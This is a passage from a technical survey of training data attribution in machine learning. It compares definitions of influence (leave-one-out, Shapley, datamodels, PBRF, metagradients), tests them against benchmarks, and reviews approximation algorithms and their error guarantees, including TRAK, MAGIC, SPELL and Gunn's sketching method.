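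But the methods probably also fail. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know, so there was little doubt about where it had learned them. BM25 still retrieved the sources better than TracIn or embedding similarity did. The fragments that normalisation pushed up the rankings are also hard to defend as the main sources of a fact.

Retrieval scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but retraining the model without each method's highest-ranked passages in turn could. If the model lost the fact without BM25's passages but kept it without TrackStar's, TrackStar would have missed influential text. The opposite result would show that the passages that state a fact aren't always the ones the model learns it from.

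### Testing groups instead of documents

Another way to handle noisy document scores is to make claims only about large groups of documents. Riedl's team did this with 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They sampled 5.68 million documents from the training data of OLMo3-7B, an open language model, aiming for 10,000 in each bin. If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores reduces the typical error by a factor of 100.

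SocialIQA is a benchmark of questions about everyday social situations. Its influence scores across the bins had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for three other benchmarks, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. The scores for those three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other.

For each topic in their unlearning check, the team made the model forget the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and separately made it forget random documents from the same topic. Three seeds gave 72 comparisons per benchmark. On Riedl's project page, the median extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-scoring documents is 1.60 percentage points for SocialIQA. It is 0.20 for science knowledge and 0.17 for social-science knowledge, with intervals that include zero. For science reasoning it is −0.26, so forgetting random documents did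 slightly more damage. The paper's August 2026 revision reports this selective damage in two other models as well, although the map of influential bins differed between them.

The unlearning check therefore gives clear support for one of the four benchmarks. It compares documents within the same topic, so it doesn't directly test whether the map correctly identifies the topics that matter most. A per-document average also doesn't measure a bin's total contribution. The largest bin in the full corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample was designed to include equal numbers of documents from each.

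Still, group patterns may be more stable than rankings of individual documents. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the same kinds of data appeared at the extremes of the rankings across training runs, although the rankings of individual blocks did not carry over.

### How the choice of test decides the winner

A benchmark needs reference values, and choosing them means choosing a definition of influence. Methods that share that definition tend to do well on the benchmark, so citing their success as evidence for the definition is circular. For Bae and colleagues' fully connected network, influence functions would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark based on the PBRF but very poorly on one based on retraining from scratch.

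The dattri ratings show the same problem across methods. For neural networks, TRAK was the only method that did much better than random on the LDS, but no method, including TRAK, did better than random on leave-one-out correlation. So we can't infer from the LDS rating that TRAK finds the individual examples whose removal would matter.

Li and colleagues recommend comparing each method with a reference that has the same specification, so that a method isn't penalized for estimating a different quantity. If two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one must be inaccurate. Finding out which requires the exact target, and calculating that for a large language model often takes too much compute.

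In their paper on the dattri software library, Deng and colleagues report leave-one-out correlation, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and mislabel detection separately. They left out data selection as a test because earlier work had found problems with it. Their library also lets users attribute a function other than the training loss. They still conclude that TRAK outperforms the other methods in most settings, which helps a user only if the three tests measure the kind of influence that user cares about. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, the introduction to the quanda library, distinguishes methods that estimate the effect of retraining from those that track loss reduction, fit a surrogate model or look for similar examples, but it presents them all as approaches to the same problem.

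## What a proper definition would need to satisfy

Researchers can't settle which test of influence is right until they agree on what a definition has to do. I selected the requirements listed here from papers on attribution, optimisation and data markets. None of the main definitions meets all of them.

### A stated question with a checkable answer

A definition should specify the behaviour, the intervention and the training process, because changing any of them can change the ranking. Naming the quantity is not enough, since *MAGIC* uses "exact influence function" for the derivative of one recorded run, while most papers use "influence function" for the inverse-Hessian formula. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege argues that papers on learners that collect their own data disagree mostly because they study different counterfactuals, and less because some estimators are worse.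 For example, the unit might be an item in the dataset or one particular use of it, and the result might concern the final model or an earlier checkpoint. TrackStar's scores fail the requirement to specify an intervention, because they depend on the other test queries and no change to the training data corresponds to that dependence.

The quantity also has to exist for real training, which is non-convex, random and often stops early. The classical influence function needs damping to meet this requirement, and Deng and colleagues note that the damping strength is hard to tune without a clear ground truth. Because an example's true effect varies between runs, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) recommends treating scores as distributions. *f-INE* (2025) builds this variation into a new definition, which uses a hypothesis test to compare the distribution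 of gradient products with and without the example.

An experiment should be able, in principle, to show that a score is wrong. A cosine similarity of 0.6 presented as a document's influence doesn't meet this requirement, because no retraining result could show that it should have been 0.5. The experiment doesn't have to be practical to run in full. Calculating exact Shapley values for 50 examples would require training about $10^{15}$ models, but training a sample of them could still reveal a bad estimate.

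### Redundant data and groups

A definition should give different scores to a useless document and a useful document that has a copy elsewhere in the data. The leave-one-out effect is zero for both.

Definitions that meet these requirements can still treat redundancy differently. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) placed 50 customers and 20 possible facility sites on a map and scored each site by how well it served the customers. Sites with high Shapley values typically had many customers nearby, while those with high Banzhaf values often had many customers and few competing sites, because the Banzhaf value gives less credit than the Shapley value does for service that other sites could provide.

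A definition also needs to specify how a group's score relates to its members' scores. Adding up the members' scores ignores interactions between them, but it is convenient because the same scores can be reused for groups of any size, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out.

Under the Banzhaf value, merging two examples into a single unit gives that unit the sum of their scores. Han and colleagues list this property, called 2-efficiency, among the axioms that determine the Banzhaf value. But merging can change the scores of examples outside the pair. For example, with three copies of a document, each scores 1/4. Merging two of them gives a unit with a score of 1/2, and the third copy's score also rises to 1/2, even though that copy is unchanged.

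### Rewriting the weights

Many settings of a network's weights give the same outputs. A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) notes that this can be done to each hidden unit separately. An influence score meant to explain a model's outputs should be the same for two networks whose outputs never differ.

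The product of gradients fails this requirement. Take a two-layer network with two hidden units,

$$f(x)=u_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1)+u_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x_2),$$

where all four weights are 1 and the loss is half the squared error. There are four training examples. Two have the input $(3,0)$, with targets 2 and 4, and two have the input $(0,2)$, with targets 1 and 3. The errors cancel within each pair, so the network is at a minimum. Call the example with target 2 A and the one with target 1 B, and let the behaviour be the output on $(1,1)$.

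With the weights in the order $w_1,u_1,w_2,u_2$, doubling $w_2$ and halving $u_2$ changes the gradient of the behaviour from $(1,1,1,1)$ to $(1,1,\tfrac12,2)$ and the gradient of B's loss from $(0,0,2,2)$ to $(0,0,1,4)$. The gradient of A's loss stays at $(3,3,0,0)$.

| Score | A, before and after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 6 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Inverse curvature, no damping | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
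| Inverse curvature, damping of 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Inverse curvature, damping of 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The gradient product ranks A first before the change and B first after it, although the two networks are the same function. The undamped score doesn't change. If a matrix $D$ rescales the weights, gradients become $D^{-\top}g$ and the Hessian becomes $D^{-\top}HD^{-1}$. Where the inverse exists, the factors cancel:

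$$(D^{-\top}g_q)^\top\,(D\,H^{-1}D^\top)\,(D^{-\top}g_k)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_k.$$

However, $H$ has no ordinary inverse at this minimum, because rescaling a unit changes no output and so leaves the loss flat in that direction. The table's undamped scores come from solving $Hv=g_k$ and taking $g_q^\top v$. This works because rescaling doesn't change the loss on any single example, so the gradients have no component in the flat direction.

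Damping makes the matrix invertible, but its penalty on changes to the weights depends on how the model is parametrised. With damping of 10, the ranking flips just as it does for the gradient product. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves that rescaling can make the largest curvature at such a minimum arbitrarily large, so the same damping can have a large effect on one version of a model and a negligible effect on another. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows how to make Hessian-based measures invariant again by using a rule for distances between weights that transforms with the parametrisation. Damping could use such a rule in place of the identity matrix, but the choice of rule would then be part of the definition.

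A reasonable objection to requiring invariance is that two networks can compute the same function and still train differently. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives an example in which two such networks compute very different functions after one update, and the gradient product correctly reflects this difference. I think invariance should therefore apply to scores that explain what a model does now, and not to predictions about training it further. Invariance matters most in an audit, where a company could rescale a few units before handing over the weights to move an embarrassing document down the ranking without changing any output.

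### Several stages of training

Developers usually pretrain a language model and then fine-tune it, so a definition should cover the effect of a pretraining document on the fine-tuned model. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, starting at 0. Pretraining on one document moves it to 4. Fine-tuning then takes ten steps, each halving the remaining distance to 10, and $\theta$ ends at 9.994. Without the document it would have ended at 9.990, so the document raised the final value by only about 0.004.

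A score that uses only the final weights has the wrong sign here. At $\theta = 9.994$, a gradient step on the document would move $\theta$ back down towards 4, so the document appears to lower the value. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls the classical influence function a static view, and argues that models which develop in stages need a different kind of measure. If the later stages use data that the model produces, the definition also has to specify whether the altered model would collect new data.

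### Copying data to raise a score

When scores determine payment, suppliers have a reason to manipulate them. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) argues that Shapley's fairness conditions need to include robustness to replication when goods can be copied freely, because sellers can raise their share by duplicating their data. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect with images of handwritten digits. One party had 0s and 8s, and the other had 2s and 8s and created four replicas of itself. As it added replicas, the copying party's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. With a payoff designed for this problem instead of accuracy, the two parties' values were equal and copying brought no gain.

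Han and colleagues call a valuation rule replication-robust if a supplier can never increase the total value assigned to their data by adding copies of it. They show that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out meet this condition but the Shapley value does not. Under the Banzhaf value, each copy contributes only in subsets that contain no other copy, so adding $k$ copies multiplies the supplier's total by $(k+1)/2^k$, which is 1 for one extra copy and 3/4 for two.

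The result assumes that a copy adds nothing once another is present, which may not hold in real training. In the earlier example of the mean, a supplier who submitted 10 twice instead of once would raise their total from 2 to 2.4. The definition of robustness also doesn't cover harm to other people. Under leave-one-out, a rival could reduce someone's score to zero by uploading a copy of their document.

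Besides the danger of copying, one participant in shared training can inflate its score without reducing the model's accuracy, as Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*.

### The main definitions compared

The entries below are my own assessments. They assume that the behaviour depends only on the model's outputs, and that the datamodel is fitted without a penalty on its weights. "Run derivative" means the metagradient of one recorded run.

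| Requirement | Single removal | Shapley | Datamodel | PBRF | Run derivative | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question fully specified | If one states how to retrain | If one states how to retrain | Also needs a sampling rate | Yes, once $\lambda$ is fixed | Yes, by the recorded run | Also needs a measure of difference |
| Exists for real training | Yes, for one seed or on average | Yes, if a model with no data has a score | Yes, as a least-squares fit | Yes, with damping | Only if training is smooth | Yes, designed for randomness |
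| Experiment can check it | Yes, by retraining | Roughly, by sampling subsets | Yes, on new subsets | Yes, by running its optimisation | Yes, by a small reweighting | Yes, with many seeds |
| Redundant differs from useless | No, both get 0 | Yes, copies share credit | Weakly at high sampling rates | Weakly, as other copies remain | Weakly, as other copies remain | No, other copies remain |
| Groups and single examples | Remove the group, as effects don't add | Scores sum to the whole dataset's effect | Scores add, with measurable error | Rates add, removals don't | Rates add, removals don't | Remove the group, as effects don't add |
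| Same after rewriting weights | Yes, with retraining from scratch | Yes, with retraining from scratch | Yes, with retraining from scratch | No, because of damping | Yes, the run stays fixed | Yes, with retraining from scratch |
| Covers several stages | Yes, if one repeats them all | Yes, if one repeats them all | Yes, if one repeats them all | No, uses one loss at the final weights | Yes, if later data stay fixed | Yes, if one repeats them all |
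| Copying doesn't pay | If copies add nothing | No, the copier's share rises | If copies add nothing and the rate is at least ½ | If copies add nothing | If copies add nothing | If copies add nothing |

The datamodel's limit of ½ follows from the same reasoning as the Banzhaf result. At sampling rate $a$, one extra copy multiplies the supplier's total by $2(1-a)$, which exceeds 1 when $a$ is below ½.

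### Requirements that conflict

Some of the gaps in the table are unavoidable because no score can always match the effect of each single removal and also sum to the total effect. Suppose a training set contains two redundant copies of a document, where removing either one alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1. A score that matches the single-removal effects must give 0 to each copy, so the scores sum to 0 instead of 1.

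The same conflict occurs when examples depend on each other. If the model learns a fact only when two different documents are both in the training data, removing either one has an effect of 1. These individual effects sum to 2, but removing both documents also has an effect of 1.

Fair division also conflicts with resistance to copying. Suppose there are $m$ copies of the document and one supplier owns $c$ of them. If identical examples must get equal scores (symmetry) and the scores must sum to 1 (efficiency), each copy gets $1/m$, and the supplier gets $c/m$. Uploading another copy changes this to $(c+1)/(m+1)$, which is larger unless the supplier already owns every copy. The argument applies to any rule that satisfies both conditions, including the Shapley value. A buyer can avoid the problem by scoring each supplier as one unit, but this fails if a supplier uses several identities.

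A single score also can't be correct for every training run if the runs respond differently. In the earlier swap case, the average effect of 0 is stable but wrong for both runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves the related result that no ranking of a model's input features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. The paper's remedy is also to average over models.

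### One definition or many

Li and colleagues hold that influence has meaning only relative to a specification, and in their experiments no single measure of behaviour was best for every method and task. Hammoudeh and Lowd wrote their survey to help people choose the method that suits their application. On this view, influence cannot be reduced to a single quantity, so each user should state which quantity they want to estimate.

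Other researchers look for a target that could serve as a standard. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* calls the change in test loss after removing a group a natural "ground truth". Wei and colleagues propose further training as the gold standard when only the final model is available, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues want to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. These proposals differ, and none gives a reason to use one definition for every purpose. The best argument for a standard is practical, though I have no source for it. If each company chooses its own definition, an auditor can't compare two companies' reports and a supplier can't trust a payment.

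The plural position works well when the purpose is to explain an output. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one passage caused a deployed model's answer. The passage appears only once in the training data, and the model has memorised it, assigning it a probability of 0.999. Its gradient is therefore tiny, so an influence function will probably rank it low, even though the model might not reproduce the passage without having trained on it. Deng and colleagues credit Hammoudeh and Lowd with identifying this "low-loss penalty". If the auditor declares the estimand, readers can interpret the low rank correctly. A standard would also make audits comparable, but not all auditors would have the access needed to compute it.

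Explanations face another difficulty under either position. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a training example may score highly because it shares a different feature with the query, one that merely occurs alongside the feature of interest. A score for a whole document can't show which of its features mattered.

Filtering data needs an agreed definition of influence less than the other uses do. A developer who wants to know how the next model will perform without a group of documents can train a model without them and measure its performance. Developers can compare two filtering methods in the same way, even if the methods define influence quite differently. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by how useful they are for pretraining decisions when given equal resources. It also says that the examples that most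 influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

I find the case for a standard definition strongest when influence determines payment. If three people each supply a copy of the same document, the developer would prefer removal and pay nothing, while the suppliers would prefer the Shapley value and get a third each. The two sides therefore have to agree on a definition before anyone computes a score. But that agreement is a term of their contract, and it is no reason to use the same definition for explanation or filtering. It would also need rules that none of the definitions in the table include, such as how similar two documents must be to count as copies.

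## Which principled approximation algorithms are missing

An agreed definition settles what an influence score should equal, but for a large model the score has to be approximated. A principled approximation algorithm has a stated estimand, conditions that a user can check, an error bound or at least a usable error estimate, and known computational requirements.

### The form of a guarantee

Let $I(D,q)$ be the exact effect on query $q$ of removing a group $D$, and let $\hat I(D,q)$ be the estimate. A full guarantee would state that, for every group of at most $d$ examples and every query that meets some checkable condition,

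$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat I(D,q)-I(D,q)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

and it would give the cost in terms of $n$, $p$, $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The probability is over the algorithm's own random choices.

The error bound also has to be smaller than the effects being estimated. One example's effect typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so with a million examples a bound of 0.001 may be larger than every effect.

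Some methods based on retraining already have guarantees of this kind. Wang and Jia give a bound for the Banzhaf value, and Feldman and Zhang proved a guarantee for subsampled influence (described by Hammoudeh and Lowd). Both require training a great many models. Guarantees are missing for methods that need only a few training runs.

### Bounds for convex models

For convex models, a short argument bounds the error of two estimates that take little compute. Let $F$ be the training loss without $z_k$. Newton's method approximates $F$ near $\hat\theta$ with a quadratic and steps to that quadratic's minimum. The influence function takes almost the same step, but uses the Hessian of the full loss instead of that of $F$.

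Suppose $F$ has curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction and a Hessian that changes at a rate of at most $M$. Suppose also that the loss on $z_k$ is convex, with a gradient of length at most $g$ and curvature of at most $L$ at $\hat\theta$.

1. The gradient of $F$ at $\hat\theta$ is $-\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)/n$, so the new minimum is at most $g/(\lambda n)$ away.
2. The error of a Newton step is at most $M/(2\lambda)$ times the square of that distance.
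3. Using the full Hessian adds at most $Lg/(\lambda^2n^2)$.

The errors in the parameters are therefore at most

$$\text{Newton step: }\frac{Mg^2}{2\lambda^3n^2},\qquad \text{influence function: }\frac{Mg^2}{2\lambda^3n^2}+\frac{Lg}{\lambda^2n^2}.$$

Both error bounds shrink as $1/n^2$, while the movement shrinks as $1/n$, so the relative error goes to zero as the dataset grows. For the mean of four numbers, the curvature is constant, so $M=0$ and the Newton step gives exactly −2 when we remove the 10. The influence function's error bound is 0.67, and its actual error is 0.5. For a group of $m$ examples, $g$ and $L$ both grow by a factor of $m$, so the error bounds grow as $m^2$.

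Such a bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. With $n=50{,}000$ and $g=M=1$, the Newton bound is a tenth of the largest possible movement when $\lambda=0.01$, but ten times that movement when $\lambda=0.001$. In a neural network, many directions are flat or curve downward, so no positive $\lambda$ exists.

### The theory of TRAK

TRAK applies a Newton step to a linearised network with projected gradients. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each of these approximations adds to the estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Its theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples, that the data come from a model of the same form, and that the losses are smooth with well-behaved Hessians.

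They compared two extremes, a query identical to the training example and one independent of the training data. In the table, $b$ is the length of the true parameter vector, which they assume is large, and $r$ is how many numbers the projection keeps. The entries show how each quantity scales, ignoring small factors.

| Quantity | Identical query | Independent query |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
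| Error from linearisation | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from the Newton step | $b^2/n^{3/2}$ | $b/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after projection | $(b^2/n)\,(r/p)$ | $(b/n)\sqrt{r/p}$ |

The Newton step's error is smaller than the influence by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so it is negligible. The linearisation error is as large as the influence, so the sizes of the scores are unreliable. Linearised scores still separate the two cases, because the identical query's score remains about $b$ times as large as the other query's. Projection can remove that separation by shrinking the larger score more than the smaller one. $r$ must be much larger than $p/b^2$ to preserve the separation.

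A simulation with 200 parameters showed the same pattern. Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the scores for identical queries by the 95th percentile for independent ones, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearisation, and the Newton step did not change it. Projecting to 100 numbers reduced it to 1.11, and projecting to 20 reduced it to 0.42.

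This helps explain why TRAK can find strongly related examples even though, according to the paper, it does not preserve the exact ranking. But most users need to order thousands of examples that are all somewhat related to the query. The main theorems also exclude models with more parameters than examples, which are common in deep learning. Users can't check the condition on $r$ either, because $b$ depends on the unknown true parameters.

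### What the hardness results rule out

Hammoudeh and Lowd's statement that finding one example's exact effect can be NP-complete rests on a 1992 paper by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just three units can fit a given training set. Computing influence exactly can therefore be intractable if influence is defined by comparing the best possible model with an example to the best possible model without it.

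But real training takes a fixed number of gradient steps rather than searching for the best possible weights. With a fixed seed, $n+1$ training runs give the exact leave-one-out effect of each of the $n$ training examples. That takes far too much compute for a large model, but the compute grows only in proportion to $n$. The worst-case result also doesn't rule out good approximations on ordinary data.

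Hammoudeh and Lowd note that when training is random, estimating one example's average effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires training on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models. For 50,000 examples and $\sigma=0.01$, that is about 500 million models. This count assumes separate retraining for each example, so it doesn't apply to methods that share models between examples or differentiate through a training run.

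### A guarantee for deep networks, under one assumption

The closest thing to a full guarantee for neural networks comes from Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. The estimand is the behaviour after removing a group, with the seed and data order fixed. Each example has a downweight $u_i$, which is 0 in ordinary training and 1 if the example is removed. The final behaviour is then a function of these downweights, and one can expand it as a Taylor series. For the earlier run with two identical examples, the final parameter is

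$$\theta = 3-u_1-u_2-u_1u_2.$$

MAGIC uses only the linear terms, so it misses the product term's contribution to the effect of removing both copies.

A full series has about $n^2$ coefficients for pairs and $n^3$ for triples, far too many to store. Gunn's method measures random mixtures of them instead.

1. Choose a random complex number $a_i$ for each example and set $u_i=a_iz$, where $z$ is a symbol.
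2. Run training with polynomials in $z$ in place of ordinary numbers, dropping high powers. The two-example run gives $3-(a_1+a_2)z-a_1a_2z^2$.
3. Repeat with many sets of random numbers and store the resulting models.
4. When someone supplies a query and a group, evaluate the query on every stored model and combine the results, using the random numbers that belong to the group.

For a group of $d$ examples, the error is at most $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4\sqrt d)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The function $\alpha$ depends on how fast the Taylor coefficients shrink at higher degrees, and Gunn calls a training process stable if the coefficients shrink fast enough. Preparation takes roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Unlike MAGIC, the method doesn't require the queries in advance.

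Gunn tested stability on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, after making its training slightly smoother. The coefficients shrank quickly enough up to degree 100. In one test, the method used 500 sets of random numbers to predict what the model's loss on "max" would be if all 18 names containing an "x" were removed from the training data. Predictions that included higher-order terms were more accurate than linear ones. Gunn did not measure how stability changes with model or dataset size, so we don't know whether the guarantee would be useful for a large model.

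The method also needs over 60,000 runs for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, using the constants in the proof. Those constants may be pessimistic, but ranking single examples takes many runs regardless. With $K$ runs, the random error in one example's linear term is about $\sqrt{n/K}$ times the size of a typical example's effect, so $K$ has to be around $n$, about as many runs as leaving out each example in turn. For a group of $d$ examples that all push the behaviour in the same direction, about $n/d$ runs are enough. The method therefore suits Gunn's own example, removing all of one artist's work, better than it suits ranking every document.

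### Many queries from fewer replays

MAGIC needs one backward replay of training for each query. MAGE and SPELL, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, share a smaller number of replays among many queries. Their target is the influence matrix $Y$, which has a row for each query and a column for each training example. Each row is that query's metagradient. By the chain rule,

$$Y=V^\top J,$$

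where the columns of $V$ are the queries' gradients at the final parameters, and $J$ records how those parameters respond to each example's weight. $J$ is too large to compute in full, but software can multiply vectors by it. Each round of the two algorithms has three steps.

1. Add up the query gradients with chosen coefficients $c$, and start a replay from the sum. Because differentiation is linear, the replay returns the same combination of the rows, $u=c^\top Y$.
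2. Run training forward, tracking how the final parameters would respond if the examples' weights moved in the direction $u$. Multiplying this response by each query's gradient gives the inner product of $u$ with every row of $Y$.
3. Update the estimate of each row, which is its projection onto the subspace spanned by all the measurements so far.

After $B$ rounds, the estimate is exact for any row that lies in the subspace, even if no replay measured that query on its own.

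The best combination of queries to measure depends on the objective. Suppose three queries have the rows $(10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and there is compute for only one replay. Measuring the first query leaves a squared error of 2, while measuring the sum of the other two leaves 100. The first query is the better choice for reconstruction, which is MAGE's aim. For attribution, which SPELL aims for and the LDS measures, the sum is better because it gets two of the three rows right.

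In general, the best subspace for reconstruction is the one that captures the most squared length from the rows of $Y$. The best subspace for attribution is approximately the one that captures the most squared length after every row is scaled to length 1. Finding either subspace exactly would require knowing $Y$. MAGE instead uses the inner products between the query gradients and measures their main directions in order. SPELL follows MAGE for the first few rounds, then also divides by an estimate of each row's length, based on the part measured so far.

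Chen and colleagues tested both of them on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table gives results for 500 queries. Every method except MAGIC used 100 replays. The error is relative to the size of $Y$, and the LDS is for removals of 1% of the data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 LDS | TinyStories error | TinyStories LDS |
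|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| First 100 queries only | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| MAGIC, 500 replays | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 |

SPELL reached only about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the replays. Better combinations would help only a little, since the LDS was only 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on TinyStories even when Chen and colleagues used the full matrix to choose the subspace for attribution.

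The overall error can also be low when the results for most queries are poor. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the rows held 99% of the total squared length. Using 500 replays, MAGE had an overall relative error of 0.0045, but the average error per query was 45%. Users can detect this imbalance in advance from the lengths of the query gradients, which ranked the rows by length almost perfectly.

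Several steps remain heuristic. MAGE's choice of combinations is justified only if $J$ roughly preserves the inner products between query gradients, which Chen and colleagues do not prove. SPELL underestimates row lengths because it uses only the measured part. Neither algorithm bounds the error for a particular query.

A few extra forward passes could fill part of this gap. If $x$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one forward pass gives $Y_qx$ for every query $q$, and averaging $(Y_qx)^2$ over several such passes estimates the squared length of row $Y_q$. Subtracting the squared length of the measured part would estimate how much of each row is missing. This would estimate the error in the metagradient, but not the further error from using the metagradient to predict the effect of a removal.

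The language-model test covered only the fine-tuning stage, which had 2,048 examples and 256 steps. At that size, retraining without each example would take 2,048 short runs and give exact leave-one-out effects for any number of queries. If MAGIC needs its usual three to five training runs per query, 500 queries would take 1,500 to 2,500 runs. Sharing replays becomes worthwhile when training examples far outnumber queries, as they do in pretraining, but the experiments did not cover pretraining.

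### The missing algorithms

The following table specifies six algorithms that would fill the main gaps. Each would also need a stated error and a known cost.

| Problem | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Many queries at pretraining scale | A recorded pretraining run and thousands of queries | A score for every document and query, at the cost of a few training runs |
| Large groups | A recorded run and a group, such as a tenth of the data | The effect of removing the whole group |
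| Final model only | The final weights and the training data | The effect of retraining without an example, or the range it must lie in |
| Distribution of runs | A training recipe and an example or group | The change in the distribution of behaviour across seeds |
| Model-dependent data | A log from a learner that affects its own data | The effect of changing one update, including its effect on later data |
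| Error bars | One score and the run it came from | An interval that contains the true effect with a stated probability |

At pretraining scale, the compute required is only part of the obstacle. Lee and colleagues' full-run metagradients were too large to be useful, so computing the same derivative faster would not help. The missing algorithm needs a quantity that still predicts the effect of removing data when training runs for hundreds of thousands of steps. The best partial results are SPELL, for queries known in advance, and Gunn's method, for queries that are not.

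For large groups, the linear approximation fails, and higher-order terms become harder to estimate as the group grows. Gunn's method is again the best partial result, but at the rate of decay seen in microgpt, its error bound eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the group's size. Training models on random subsets doesn't solve the problem either, because if each model trains on 70% of the data, only about six models in a million will have been trained without any of a given ten examples.

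A harder version of this problem is to find the group as well as measure its effect. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes finding the smallest set of data whose removal would suppress a harmful capability. Another problem on the agenda, listed as having no known prior work, is predicting behaviours that emerge only when two kinds of data are mixed.

When only the final weights and the data are available, no algorithm can recover the effect that an example had during training. The earlier two-example run started at 0, used a step size of 0.5 and ended at 3. A run on the same data that started at 2 with a step size of 0.293 would also end at 3, but skipping one copy's step lowers the final value by 1 in the first run and by 0.41 in the second. For convex models trained to their minimum, the history doesn't matter and the bounds above apply. For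 neural networks, the best partial results, such as the PBRF and Wei and colleagues' further training, instead address how the finished model would respond.

An algorithm that estimates influence on the distribution of runs has to detect a small shift, including any change in which minimum the runs reach, amid the ordinary variation between seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' method, which shifts each of several trained models by its unrolled response, is the best partial result for the whole distribution, but it has no bound for a finite number of models. Feldman and Zhang's estimator has a bound only for the average effect.

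Rege proved that when a model affects its own data, the log may not contain enough information to determine the influence of training data. The best partial result is Rege's reweighting method, which works when the learner affects later data only through actions whose probabilities are known. AISI's new questions include the broader problem of modelling how a policy and its training data change together.

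Error bars are difficult because the error of a linear prediction depends on higher derivatives along the whole run. The best partial result is the error proxy from *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. At each step, it estimates the error in parameter $i$ as roughly

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\dot\theta_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right),$$

where $\dot\theta_t$ is the predicted shift in the parameters and $v_{t,i}$ is AdamW's running average of squared gradients. Doubling the predicted shift therefore quadruples the estimated error. The proxy needs only one extra Hessian–vector product per step, but the formula leaves out unknown constants, so it can't give an interval by itself.

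With about a hundred retrainings, one could calibrate a proxy for the error of an influence score using conformal prediction, a standard statistical method. One would choose 99 training examples at random, retrain without each one in turn, and divide the actual error of each example's score by its proxy. Multiplying another random example's proxy by the 95th smallest of these ratios gives an error bar with at least a 95% chance of covering the true effect. This guarantee holds even if the linear approximation is poor, though the interval may then be wide. It doesn't hold for an example chosen for its high score, since such examples may have unusually large errors. To cover those, one could draw the 99 examples from the thousand with the highest scores, and the guarantee would then apply to a random member of that thousand.
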